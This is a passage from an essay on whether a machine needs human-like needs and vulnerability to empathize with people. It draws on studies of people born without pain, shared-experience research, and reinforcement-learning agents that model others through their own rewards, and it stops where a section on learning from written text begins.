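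With 13 people in each group, a study can easily miss a moderate difference between the groups, and correlations within each group are unreliable. The patients' brains had also had a lifetime to adapt. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that when hypnosis briefly reduced ordinary people's own pain, some of their brain responses to other people's pain fell as well. It raises the possibility that the patients' insula and cingulate cortex respond because of deliberate perspective-taking rather than by the usual route.

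This difference between a temporary and a lifelong lack may explain why the results from the placebo experiments and the patients seem to conflict. Someone who takes an inert pill has always judged other people's pain partly by her own reactions and has no reason to stop during the experiment, so when her reactions weaken, her estimates fall too. A person who has never had those reactions has had to learn to judge pain from other people's faces, words and behavior instead.

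One patient's own account is less encouraging than the test results. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a doctor interviews Paul, a 34-year-old man who has never felt physical pain, though he estimates that he has broken bones hundreds of times. Paul has trouble empathizing with people who are hurt. "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself," he says. But he does know what a broken heart and the death of a relative are like, and as far as he can tell, he feels loss as deeply as anyone else.

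Paul's childhood shows how badly self-simulation could mislead him. He once jumped off a garage roof after his father told him he was free to break both his legs and spend two months in the hospital. He broke them and loved his stay because everyone made a fuss of him. If he had judged another child with a broken leg by his own experience, he would have concluded the child was having a wonderful time.

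His case also bears on the proposal to make machines vulnerable. Paul's body is at least as easy to damage as anyone else's, and his condition can be fatal. His youngest sister, who also had it, died of sepsis at thirteen months, partly because she showed none of the distress that would have alerted her doctors. Yet Paul's vulnerability did not teach him what an injury is like for other people. A robot with worn joints and no spare parts would likewise share people's vulnerability only in the sense that its body could be damaged.

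Paul's remark doesn't contradict Danziger's findings. He says that understanding pain is hard, not that he can't tell when someone is in pain. He may mean the fuller understanding that Mary lacks. The patients in the 2006 study also varied more than other people did, so some presumably found it harder than others.

### When the target's body works differently

A person can also be familiar with a feeling but not with what causes it in someone else. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety told 23 volunteers about patients with a rare neurological disease, which the researchers had made up. These patients supposedly felt pain when a cotton swab touched them but only a touch when a needle went into their skin. The volunteers looked at photographs of hands with a needle or a swab, some supposedly belonging to these patients and others to patients with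 ordinary sensations, and had to imagine what each patient felt.

Participants rated a painful touch of the swab about as painful as a painful injection, and both activated the insula and cingulate cortex. So people can attach a familiar feeling to a cause that would never produce it in them. The areas that process touch and movement responded more when an ordinary patient was in pain, which suggests that this bodily part of the response depends more on how similar the patient is to the observer.

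The volunteers had more trouble judging what patients felt when an injection didn't hurt. After some of the photographs, they saw the patient's face and had to decide whether its expression matched what the patient felt. They were wrong 8.7 percent of the time for painless injections, compared with 0.6 percent when a swab touched an ordinary patient, which was also painless. They also took longer to decide about the painless injections and found them more distressing to imagine. Brain areas that help people suppress a habitual response became more active. The volunteers knew that the needle didn't hurt but still had to overcome their own reaction to it, which is a version of Goldman's quarantine problem.

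An observer without such reactions would have nothing to overcome. Paul would presumably find it easy to believe that a needle doesn't hurt. Similarly, a robot that never feels cold would not be tempted to fetch a blanket for a resident who likes her room at 60°F. But the experiment shows much less about whether anyone can simulate an unfamiliar feeling, because all the volunteers had felt pain and only had to imagine it in an unusual place.

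People born without a limb feel pain but lack one of the places where others feel it. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that pictures of injuries to the missing body part distress them. The pictures activate brain regions involved in emotion, such as the front of the insula, and the review attributes their understanding of the injury to inference. They seem able to draw on the general unpleasantness of pain without a map of the hand or foot in which to locate it.

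Some theories of self-simulation hold that people recognize an expression by copying it slightly and noticing how that feels. If so, people with Moebius syndrome, who are usually born unable to move their faces, should have trouble reading other people's expressions. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 of them in 2010 and found that they recognized facial expressions about as well as a comparison group. A robot with a rigid face might therefore recognize the woman's frown without copying it. However, people with Moebius syndrome still get angry and sad.

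### One missing feeling or a whole system of needs

The people in these studies who lack one feeling still have many others. Paul has never felt physical pain, but he has been hungry, frightened and bereaved. He also has a human body, and parents who spent years telling him what would hurt. When he tries to understand a toothache, he can start from grief, fear or the misery of unrequited love. The robot may have nothing to start from except falling charge and collision alarms. So even if people can empathize with a feeling they lack, it doesn't follow that a machine with no feelings at all can do so.

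Danziger's results give this objection some support. If the patients were using other bad feelings to understand pain, those who respond more strongly to other people's emotions should have rated it higher. They did in the 2006 study, where the patients' pain ratings for both faces and accidents were strongly related to their emotional empathy. The comparison group showed no such relation. The brain regions that responded in the second study also respond to grief and social exclusion, and Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on this kind of pain. But people who are moved by others' emotions have probably also paid more attention to them since childhood, so the more empathetic patients may have rated pain higher because they had learned more about it.

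How the evidence from these patients affects the argument depends on which explanation is right. If the patients simulate physical pain by starting from grief and fear, the third premise is false, unless physical pain belongs to the same broad kind as grief and fear. But if the kinds are that broad, a robot whose damage signals steer its behavior might already have a state of the right kind.

Suppose the patients don't simulate pain at all but infer it from faces, words and circumstances. This wouldn't affect the third premise, which concerns only what self-simulation can do. It would count against the first premise, because the patients would be judging other people's pain correctly, at least when they can see a face, without using any machinery for pain.

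Either way, the patients' success counts against the argument's conclusion about cognitive empathy. It is less decisive about affective empathy. The patients had some emotional response to other people's pain, but it was weaker when they saw only the accident, and what they felt may have been closer to alarm or sadness than to pain. To fully meet the objection, an experiment would have to test people with no bodily needs or emotions, and none exist.

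### Whether sharing the experience is enough

The evidence from these patients suggests that an empathizer can do fairly well without having had the target's feeling. The proposal for vulnerable machines also depends on the claim that having had the feeling helps. Most people believe this, and say "I've been there" to reassure someone that they understand.

Sara Hodges and colleagues at the University of Oregon tested in 2010 whether sharing an experience helps people empathize. They made videos of 20 women who had just had their first baby and showed them to 20 women who had never been mothers, 20 who were pregnant with their first child, and 20 who had recently had one. The closer the viewers were to being new mothers themselves, the more concern they expressed for the women in the videos. When the women in the videos saw the viewers' responses, they also felt better understood by those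 with closer experience. But the viewers who were new mothers were no more accurate than the others about what the women in the videos had been thinking and feeling, and they tended to project their own experiences onto them.

Sharing the experience thus increased concern and the appearance of understanding, but not understanding itself. With only 20 viewers in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, accuracy about new mothers may depend mostly on knowledge anyone can have. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues asked 161 people to infer the thoughts of several new mothers. They expected people to rely on stereotypes, such as the idea that new mothers are tired and delighted with the baby, and to be more accurate as a result. A stereotype is a crude theory of what a group is like, and people can apply this one without having had a baby.

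Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, expected that people would judge another person's emotions more accurately if they had had a similar experience. In four studies, a total of 803 people watched videos of young women describing upsetting events from their own lives, such as a partner's cheating, a fight with a parent or a parent's illness. The viewers and the women themselves rated how strongly each woman had felt ten emotions, on a scale from 0 to 6. If a woman rated her sadness 5 and a viewer rated it 3, the viewer was off by 2 points. The viewers' total error across the ten emotions averaged between 16 and 19 points, depending on the study.

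In all four studies, viewers who reported more experience of similar events were less accurate. Overall, viewers whose experience was one standard deviation more similar were about 0.37 standard deviations less accurate. In the first two studies this was true only of viewers who were trying to imagine how the woman felt, while in the last two it was true whatever instructions viewers had. The result surprised the researchers. In the third study, 77 percent of viewers predicted that people who had been through something similar would understand better.

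The fourth study offers part of an explanation. Viewers who had been through a similar experience felt more concern for the woman, but also more distress themselves. Concern was associated with slightly better accuracy, and distress with considerably worse accuracy. A viewer who is remembering her own breakup may be too upset to notice that the woman on the screen is mostly angry.

None of these studies could randomly assign people similar experiences, so something else about the viewers may account for part of the association. For example, someone who tends to choose high numbers on any scale will report more similar experience and more distress, and may also overrate the woman's emotions. The second study provides better evidence that thinking about oneself makes people less accurate. Israelashvili and colleagues varied the order of the questions, and viewers who first rated how they would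 feel in the woman's place were then less accurate about how she had felt.

Similar experience may help most when the target can't show or describe what she feels, and may do harm when she can. The women in the videos talked for two or three minutes about what had happened to them, so viewers could learn a good deal by listening. Danziger's patients did worst when they saw an accident without hearing or seeing anyone's reaction to it. If similar experience does work this way, the care-home robot would benefit most from a need like the woman's when she was unable to speak.

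Long experience of a feeling doesn't reliably make people kinder about it either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* compared healthy people with people whose injuries had cut off all sensation below the chest. The injured people scored lower on questionnaires about perspective-taking and empathic concern, and those with chronic pain were less inclined to respond helpfully to others. But a spinal injury changes so much else in a person's life that the pain may not explain these differences.

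Having coped with a hardship can even make people less sympathetic to those who are failing to cope with it. In 2015, Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren reported that people who had endured an ordeal, such as bullying or unemployment, were less compassionate than others toward someone who was failing to endure the same ordeal. People tend to forget how hard an ordeal was but remember that they got through it. A robot that judged by its own record could make the same mistake. If it had often worked through the morning at 20 percent charge and reached its dock without trouble, it might rate the woman's shaking hands and short temper as an overreaction to a late lunch.

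## Experiments with artificial agents that read others through themselves

Because a programmer can choose exactly which needs an artificial agent has, simulated agents should be a good way to test whether an empathizer can use itself as a model of a target with different needs. Experimenters have less control with people, since they can't take away all of a person's needs. Since 2019, researchers have built several agents that use their own values, goals or bodily states as a guide to someone else's. Most operate in grid worlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares, and learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favor the actions that bring more reward.

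### Changing places with a cat

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) gave an agent a simple version of the ability Adam Smith described, imagining oneself in another's place. They called the method Empathic DQN, after a standard learning method, the deep Q-network. The agent learns a value function, which estimates how much reward it can expect from each action in each situation. To judge another agent's situation, the program constructs an imaginary scene in which the two have swapped places, and the agent applies its own value function to that scene. It then takes a weighted average of the result and the value of its real situation. The weights depend on a setting called selfishness, which ranges from 0, where the agent considers only the other, to 1, where it considers only itself.

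In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned one point for every step it stayed in operation. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The run ended if the robot was harmed, but if the cat was harmed, it left the room and the run continued. Since the cat was the only danger, a selfish robot benefited from getting rid of it, and the more selfish robots harmed cats more often. The less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. They had learned that collisions were bad for robots and applied this to the cat, without being told that collisions were bad for cats.

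That worked because the simulation's rules made both vulnerable to the same harm. In a second test, a robot and a human collected batteries from the same room. The first battery was worth 1 point to the robot, the next 0.9, the next 0.8 and so on, and Bussmann and colleagues assumed the same values for the human. Their shares were most equal when the robot gave itself and the human equal weight.

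Real people don't share a robot's need to recharge. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that plugging itself into a wall may be rewarding for a robot but not for a cat. If the care-home robot used their method, it would imagine itself in the woman's chair, far from the dock, and conclude that she would be better off next to the dock. They suggest two solutions but tested neither. An agent might learn which rewards to project onto which targets, so that it expected almost any creature to suffer from being crushed but didn't expect everyone to like the same food. The other agent could also signal when the projection was badly wrong.

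*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) writes the assumption behind such designs as an equation. Let R_self be the function that gives the agent's reward for an action in a situation, and R_target the function that gives the target's. Once the agent has taken the target's perspective:

R_self ≈ R_target

The paper treats this as a provisional substitute for a working theory of other minds, but in the case of a hungry woman and a robot that needs charging, it is what is in dispute.

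### Red balls for green ones

An agent can be more flexible if it allows that others may value different things. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that looks for counterparts to its own goals. In the paper's example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes licorice can't directly relate to a person enjoying licorice, but she can imagine that he is eating chocolate. Senadeera and colleagues call two agents analogous if everything that one of them values has a counterpart that the other values about as much.

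Suppose the learning agent collects red balls and watches another agent walk toward a green one. The learner would not have moved that way in the same scene, so a neural network called the imagination network alters the scene until the learner would do what the other agent did. Each alteration adds to a penalty, so the network learns to change as little as it can. Here it only needs to turn the green ball red. The learner then applies its own value function to the altered scene and attributes the resulting value to the other agent.

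In a game with three agents, the learner collected colored pellets and could take shortcuts over pellets that only the others wanted. A selfish learner, which ignored the others, used up an average of 2.38 of one agent's pellets and 1.66 of the other's. These averages fell to 1.88 and 1.25 with one version of EMOTE, and to 1.75 and 1.08 with another. In a second game, the other agent was stuck behind a door that only the learner could open. The selfish learner opened it in 44 percent of games, and the two versions of EMOTE opened it in 99 and 83 percent.

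An agent did not need to read others through itself to show this sort of consideration. Senadeera and colleagues also tested older methods that infer another agent's rewards from its behavior without using the learner's own values. In the three-agent game, one of these methods reduced the numbers to 1.90 and 1.26, almost the same as the first version of EMOTE, and its learner won as often.

Behavior alone doesn't show whether an agent that walks from A to B likes B or dislikes A, or whether its rewards are large or small. EMOTE settles both questions by borrowing the learner's values, which also puts everyone's rewards on a similar scale. This is much like Harsanyi's similarity postulate and has the same weakness. If lunch mattered ten times as much to the woman as charging did to the robot, a robot using this method would still rate the two about equally.

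The method can also produce the wrong counterpart. In a variant of the door game, one of the other agent's pellets was behind the door, and the button that opened the door was in front of it. The other agent couldn't press the button but often walked toward it. The imagination network sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's own pellets, as if the button were what the other agent wanted. A robot that saw the woman walk to the dining room every day at noon might mistake the dining room door for her equivalent of a dock.

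Senadeera and colleagues expect their method to do badly when the other agent's goals are more complex or varied than the learner's, or have no parallel among them. The woman's goals probably fit both descriptions. A robot that values only charging would have to represent her desires for lunch, a walk in the garden and her husband's photograph as desires for different kinds of charging.

### Sharing food

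The agents in those experiments have goals but no homeostatic needs. Yoshida and Man's agents come closer to the proposal for vulnerable machines because they must maintain an energy supply. The first task is based on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has access to food and the other, the Partner, does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. The Possessor can eat or pass food to the Partner. The run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

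Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts as its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

Making the Partner's drive count as the Possessor's own is what they call homeostatic coupling. The Possessor's total drive becomes:

D = D_self + w D_partner

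They set w to 0.5, so a fall in the Partner's drive is worth half as much to the Possessor as an equal fall in its own.

Only coupling gave the Possessor a reason to help. Possessors without it rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe that the Partner was starving, and their runs stayed short. Possessors with coupling kept both agents supplied. In the affective condition they passed food often but rather indiscriminately, since they couldn't tell when the Partner needed it. In the full condition, observation improved their timing, and they were more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was low.

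This follows from how rewards are calculated. In this task the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. With coupling, feeding a Partner whose energy is low earns the Possessor about 1.47. Without coupling, feeding the Partner earns it nothing, and its own energy may run low because it isn't eating. The Possessor also loses nothing when the Partner starves and the run ends, because rewards come from changes in drive. A Possessor that always keeps its energy high earns 0 at every step, so it has no future rewards to lose.

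The same pattern appeared in a row of five squares, where the Possessor had to carry food from one end to a Partner trapped at the other, and in an open field where both agents could move and find food. The field is a better test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' suggestion that looking after others often helps the agent itself, because an agent there can have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help. But an agent had such an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents gave each reward 1 percent less weight for every step of delay, so a rescue 500 steps away counted for less than a hundredth of its full value. The result might have been different if accidents had been more frequent or the agents had discounted later rewards less.

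Vulnerability alone thus did not make these agents help each other. In the 2024 version of the work, Yoshida and Man say that they introduced the coupling term, which they call hypothetical, into the reward function. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) notes that simple helping is hard to interpret because artificial agents can help for many reasons, including an explicit reward for helping and direct access to another agent's internal state. Whether an agent with built-in coupling cares about its partner is a separate question.

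In these first experiments, the Possessor also did not have to use itself as a model, because the program supplied the Partner's energy or drive directly. If the Partner had been short of water instead, and the Possessor had been able to give it some, the program could have supplied the Partner's thirst as a number. The Possessor would presumably have learned to reduce that thirst without ever having been thirsty. Coupling itself does not require the two agents to have similar needs, but similarity becomes important when the Possessor has to work out the Partner's drive for itself.

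### Reading the partner's expression

In their 2025 experiments, Yoshida and Man made the Possessor do this. Each agent displays an expression, five numbers that a fixed neural network produces from the agent's energy level. The Possessor can see the Partner's expression but not its energy. It can see both its own expression and its own energy, so it can learn to infer energy from expression. Yoshida and Man call the network that learns this a self-decoder. The Possessor then applies the self-decoder to the Partner's expression to infer the Partner's energy, and calculates the Partner's drive from that.

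They ran this version on the row of five squares, where energy varied continuously around a set point of 0 and a run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1. As a check, they also tested untrained decoders, whose connections still had random strengths. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived over 20 trials, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| What the Possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
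|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, and sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, and sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent in this world uses 0.003 units of energy per step, so one that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The Possessors without coupling did little better, which suggests that they hardly fed the Partner. With coupling and a trained decoder, the agents survived six to eight times as long. So an agent can learn to read another's need by studying its own, and use that to help.

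But the two agents were as alike as they could be. They had the same single need, the same set point, and the same food. They also had the same code for turning energy into expressions, so the self-decoder was the right decoder for the Partner from the start.

The results for untrained decoders surprised Yoshida and Man. An untrained decoder turns an expression into an arbitrary number, yet Possessors coupled to this number kept the Partner alive three to five times as long as Possessors without coupling. The effect did not appear in the first task, where energy had only two levels, and Yoshida and Man suspect it has something to do with energy being continuous.

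### What a mismatch would do

No one has repeated the experiment with agents that express themselves differently, but simple arithmetic with hypothetical numbers gives an idea of what might happen.

Suppose each agent's expression is a single number, v, and the Possessor's code is v = 2s, where s is its energy. Its decoder learns to infer s = v/2 from any expression it sees. The Partner's energy is −0.8, which is dangerously low, and its true drive is (−0.8)² = 0.64. The table shows what the Possessor would infer if the Partner used each of four codes, and how the inferred drive would change after a portion of food worth 0.1.

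| Partner's code | Expression | Inferred energy | Inferred drive | Inferred drive after feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s, the same as the Possessor's | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.5s | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.031 |
| 2s + 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −2s | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

When a Partner has the code 0.5s, its hunger looks a quarter as large as it is, and its drive a sixteenth as large. Comparing the immediate rewards for eating a small portion and for passing it on shows how this would affect the Possessor's choices. If the Possessor is short by a, eating a portion of size e lowers its own drive by about 2ae. If the Partner is short by b, passing the portion lowers the Partner's drive by about 2be, but the Possessor counts only half of that, or be. So even when the Possessor reads the Partner perfectly, passing is more rewarding only if b is greater than 2a, meaning the Partner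 is more than twice as hungry as the Possessor.

A weight of 0.5 on the Partner's drive does the Partner little good if the Possessor underestimates that drive. When the Possessor sees only a quarter of the Partner's shortage, it also sees only a quarter of the good that food does, so passing the portion seems a sixteenth as rewarding. With the weight of 0.5, the Partner then has to be more than 32 times as hungry as the Possessor to get food. Once the Possessor was short by a little over 0.03, the Partner would have to be short by more than 1, and the run would be over by then.

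The code 2s + 1.6 is like habitual cheerfulness. The Partner looks perfectly content when its energy is −0.8, and feeding it then would raise the inferred drive from 0 to 0.01, so the Possessor would lose a little reward. If the Partner's energy fell further, the Possessor would have a reason to feed it, but only until it was back at −0.8. In the open field, where an agent can't move when its energy is below −0.7, such a Partner might survive indefinitely but remain unable to move.

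With the code −2s, the Possessor infers a deviation of the right size but in the wrong direction, so it concludes that the Partner has had far too much food. Feeding still lowers the inferred drive from 0.64 to 0.49, as it should, because squaring removes the sign. A Possessor that learned by trial and error would therefore find passing food rewarding, while one that reasoned from the inferred state would keep food away from the Partner.

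The Possessor would have no sign of an error in any of these cases. Its training measures how accurately the decoder recovers the Possessor's own energy, and by that standard the decoder is perfect. To discover the error, the Possessor would need information about the Partner that didn't come from itself.

Matching codes wouldn't solve every problem either. If the Partner's set point were 0.5 instead of 0, the Possessor could correctly read the Partner's energy as 0 and conclude that the Partner needed nothing, when its drive was 0.25. If the Partner also needed water, a decoder that outputs only energy couldn't represent thirst.

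The same arithmetic may explain some of the success of the untrained decoders. A random decoder is wrong in the same way each time, so there may be some energy level at which the Partner's inferred drive is lowest, and a coupled Possessor would try to keep the Partner there. If that level lay between −1 and 1, the Partner would survive, though not at its real set point. Otherwise it would starve or be overfed. This would fit the very wide confidence intervals, which suggest that some trials went well and others badly, but it wouldn't explain why the effect was missing from the first task. If this explanation is right, the Possessor can keep the Partner alive without knowing the Partner's state, as long as the number it is trying to reduce falls when the Partner gets food.

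### Starting from a different goal

In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) tested whether an agent could use itself as a model of an agent with a different goal. They first trained an agent to gather food on a 15-by-15 grid. It earned 1 point for each of three food items and lost 0.01 points for every step. They trained another agent, the expert, to reach the lower-left edge of the same grid. It earned 1 point for getting there and also lost 0.01 points for every step.

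Kuhn and colleagues then built an observer that began as a copy of the food gatherer. The observer watched the expert and a decoy that moved at random, without being told which was pursuing a goal. It had to predict what would happen next by assuming that something like itself was choosing the moves. When its predictions failed, it could adjust its copied networks, but it was penalized for changing them too far from their starting state. After training, they had the observer play the expert's game. In five runs, it did far better than an agent moving at random and nearly as well as the expert.

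This procedure resembles the two steps that Van Boven and colleagues describe in people, who first imagine their own reaction and then correct it. The observer was initially wrong about what the expert wanted and corrected the error through observation. An empathizer who starts by projecting can therefore correct the projection, given enough evidence about the target.

It is less clear how much the food gatherer's experience contributed, because Kuhn and colleagues did not report a comparison with an observer that started from scratch. The two agents also had a lot in common apart from their goals. They moved in the same way on the same grid, with the same penalty for moving, and their programs had the same structure. Kuhn and colleagues say they have not tested how performance would decline as the agents became less alike. The observer only had to work out what the expert was doing, so the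 experiment did not test whether it would help the expert.

### Predicting a partner and valuing its payoff

Yoshida and Man's finding that observation alone doesn't produce help also holds in a quite different model. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent models its partner with the same kind of machinery it uses for itself, and gives its partner's expected payoff a weight of λ and its own a weight of 1 − λ.

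Agents with λ at 0 never cooperated with each other, even when they could learn to predict their partner's next move from its past moves. With λ at 0.6 and the same ability to predict, both agents cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. Better prediction made some difference when the agents already gave each other moderate weight, but it couldn't replace that weight.

An agent with λ at 0.6 also kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, although it predicted the defections almost perfectly. The agent got nothing and its partner got 5 points a round, whereas defecting would have given each of them 1 point. Cooperating was still the right choice by the agent's own standard, because it counted the 1 point it gave up as 0.4 and the 4 points its partner gained as 2.4.

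Self-interest can also lead to cooperation if the partner can return the favor. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose λ was only 0.3 with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated 47 percent of the time when it planned one round at a time, and 95 percent when it planned two rounds ahead. The woman in the care home can do little for the robot in return for lunch, so planning ahead alone would give it little reason to help her.

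These agents had even less need to interpret one another than Yoshida and Man's did. Both played for the same payoffs, and a point counted equally for each, so neither had to estimate how much a point was worth to its partner. Albarracin and colleagues leave agents with dissimilar models of the world to future work.

### Telling whose distress it is

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked inside a neural network for something like mirror neurons, the brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. The network played a game as Frog, alongside another character, Toad. Each loses energy on rough ground and gets stuck when it runs out. Frog can give up one unit of energy to give Toad two, and has a reason to do so because the game moves forward only if both characters do.

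In the network that Wyrick examined most closely, four of the 17 first-layer units became more active when either Frog or Toad was in distress. One of them became more than ten times as active as it was when neither was in distress. But the strongest effect of these mirror-like units was to make Frog leap forward over the rough ground, which Wyrick interprets as self-protection. Two other routes through the network led Frog to help Toad. One relied entirely on units that responded differently to Frog's distress and Toad's, while the other combined such units with mirror-like ones.

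This is to be expected, given the difference between affective empathy and care. An agent that registers distress but not whose it is has as much reason to protect itself as to help. The evidence is limited because it comes only from patterns of activity and connection strengths in one small network. The network also learned by copying moves that Wyrick's program had labeled as best, so it had no need of its own and no incentive to help beyond matching the labels.

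Frog and Toad also had identical abilities and lost energy in the same way. The game represented distress in either of them by the same digit, 9, so the network didn't have to learn that Toad's distress was like Frog's.

### Varying the needs themselves

Kuhn and colleagues varied the agents' goals, and Senadeera and colleagues varied which objects the agents valued. None of the experiments described here gave one agent a homeostatic need that the other lacked, and no known experiment does so. The agents' success therefore shows that self-simulation can work between similar agents, which is consistent with the argument about machines and humans.

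Yoshida and Man's row of squares would need only a few changes to test the argument. The Partner's expression would depend on how much water it has, and the Possessor could carry it either food or water. All the Possessors would have coupling, giving each a reason to reduce whatever drive it inferred. One would need only energy and train its decoder on its own energy and expressions. Another would need both energy and water and train its decoder on both. A third would need only energy but would train its decoder on records of other agents' expressions and thirst.

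If we count reliable help as a sign of care and the argument is right, only the Possessor with both needs will learn to bring water when the Partner is thirsty. If the one trained on records did equally well, information about thirst would have substituted for being thirsty. The result for the Possessor that sensed only its own energy would depend on how closely an expression of thirst resembled an expression of low energy. The experimenter would also have to vary that resemblance, from identical expressions to unrelated ones, to find out how much resemblance self-simulation requires.

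## Learning human needs without having them

A Possessor trained on records of other agents' thirst would learn about a need it had never had. The care-home robot could learn about people's needs in the same way, with far better records. It could watch what the residents do, ask them questions, and draw on the vast amount people have written about being hungry, hurt or bereaved. If any of these methods worked reliably, the argument's first premise, that empathy works by self-simulation, would be false.

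### Working backward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000.

Suppose the robot has a month's record of where the woman goes and when. It first guesses what things are worth to her, say 2 for lunch, 5 for the garden and −0.1 for every step she walks. It then calculates what she would do at each hour if she were trying to collect as much reward as possible. It predicts that she will be in the garden at noon, but the record shows her in the dining room. So the robot raises the value of lunch and calculates again, repeating this until its predictions fit the record. It can then predict behavior outside the record, such as which way she will go if someone blocks the corridor. The robot doesn't use its own need for charge at any step.

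The method can work well in simple worlds. In the three-agent pellet game that Senadeera and colleagues used, a learner with a method of this kind did about as well as one that interpreted the other agents' behavior using its own values.

Many different rewards explain the same behavior. Ng and Russell pointed out that if a person gets the same reward whatever she does, then anything she does is optimal, so the theory that she wants nothing fits any behavior. Some of the more sensible explanations are also hard to tell apart. The woman may go to the dining room for the food, for the company, or to get away from her neighbor's television. Watching her more helps distinguish these reasons. If she also goes at three o'clock, when there is no food but several people are playing cards, company becomes more likely.

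No amount of watching settles how strongly she wants her lunch. People don't always do what is best for them, so programs often assume only that they choose better actions more often:

P(a) = exp(k Q(a)) / Σ exp(k Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a, the sum covers all the actions b open to her, and k measures how consistently she picks the better ones. Suppose the woman can go to lunch or stay where she is, going is worth 2 more to her, and k is 1. The formula gives an 88 percent chance that she goes. If going is worth 20 more and k is 0.1, the chance is still 88 percent, because it depends only on the difference in value multiplied by k. A woman who desperately wants lunch but is easily distracted therefore looks the same as one who wants it mildly but is very single-minded.

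In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally that behavior alone can't separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it, even if the observer always prefers the simplest explanation. When a resident leaves his lunch untouched, he may not be hungry, or he may be hungry but have forgotten the tray. To choose between these explanations, the robot needs some information about the mistakes people make, for instance that people with dementia forget meals.

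The premise is about what the empathizer has to do, and the robot can use this knowledge without having been hungry itself. That is so even if, as a defender of self-simulation could argue, the knowledge must have come from someone who had been hungry.

Inverse reinforcement learning also finds what people pursue, which may not be what they need. A resident with diabetes may choose cake every afternoon. The robot would correctly infer that he wants it, but would have to learn about his blood sugar from another source.

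### Asking

The robot could also ask the woman whether she is hungry. Most people expect to learn a lot about others by imagination, without asking. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described several tests of understanding other people to 336 people, each of whom read about one test. About 68 percent predicted that test-takers would do better if they imagined themselves in the other person's position.

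In 24 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones and lies from the truth, and predicted what their partners or strangers would like. Those told to take the other person's perspective put in more effort and tended to rely less on their own preferences, but they were no more accurate. In the experiments on predicting preferences and opinions, the combined effect of this instruction on the number of correct answers was −0.01 standard deviations.

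In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues asked one partner from each of 104 couples to predict how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked, and some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements. The table gives the averages.

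| What the predictor did first | Error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Expected to get exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

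Predictors were more accurate when they asked their partners for their opinions, and most accurate when they asked about everything. Even then they got fewer than half of the answers exactly right, partly because they heard the opinions in words and had to turn them into numbers. Those who imagined their partner's day made the largest errors and overestimated their accuracy the most.

These experiments don't show that self-simulation is useless. People in the comparison groups may have been simulating anyway, in which case the instruction only told them to do more of it. Eyal and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them. Such projection works well between people who are alike, but the robot and the woman are not alike, so the robot has more to gain from asking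 her than a husband has from asking his wife.

*Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge one another's minds, also concludes that taking another's perspective improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances. But asking has limits. The other person has to know the answer and be able and willing to give it. People are often wrong about the causes of their own behavior, so the woman might sincerely blame her bad temper on the television. The robot also has to know what to ask. If it doesn't know that hunger makes people irritable, it might ask her about the television instead.

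### Learning from what people have written

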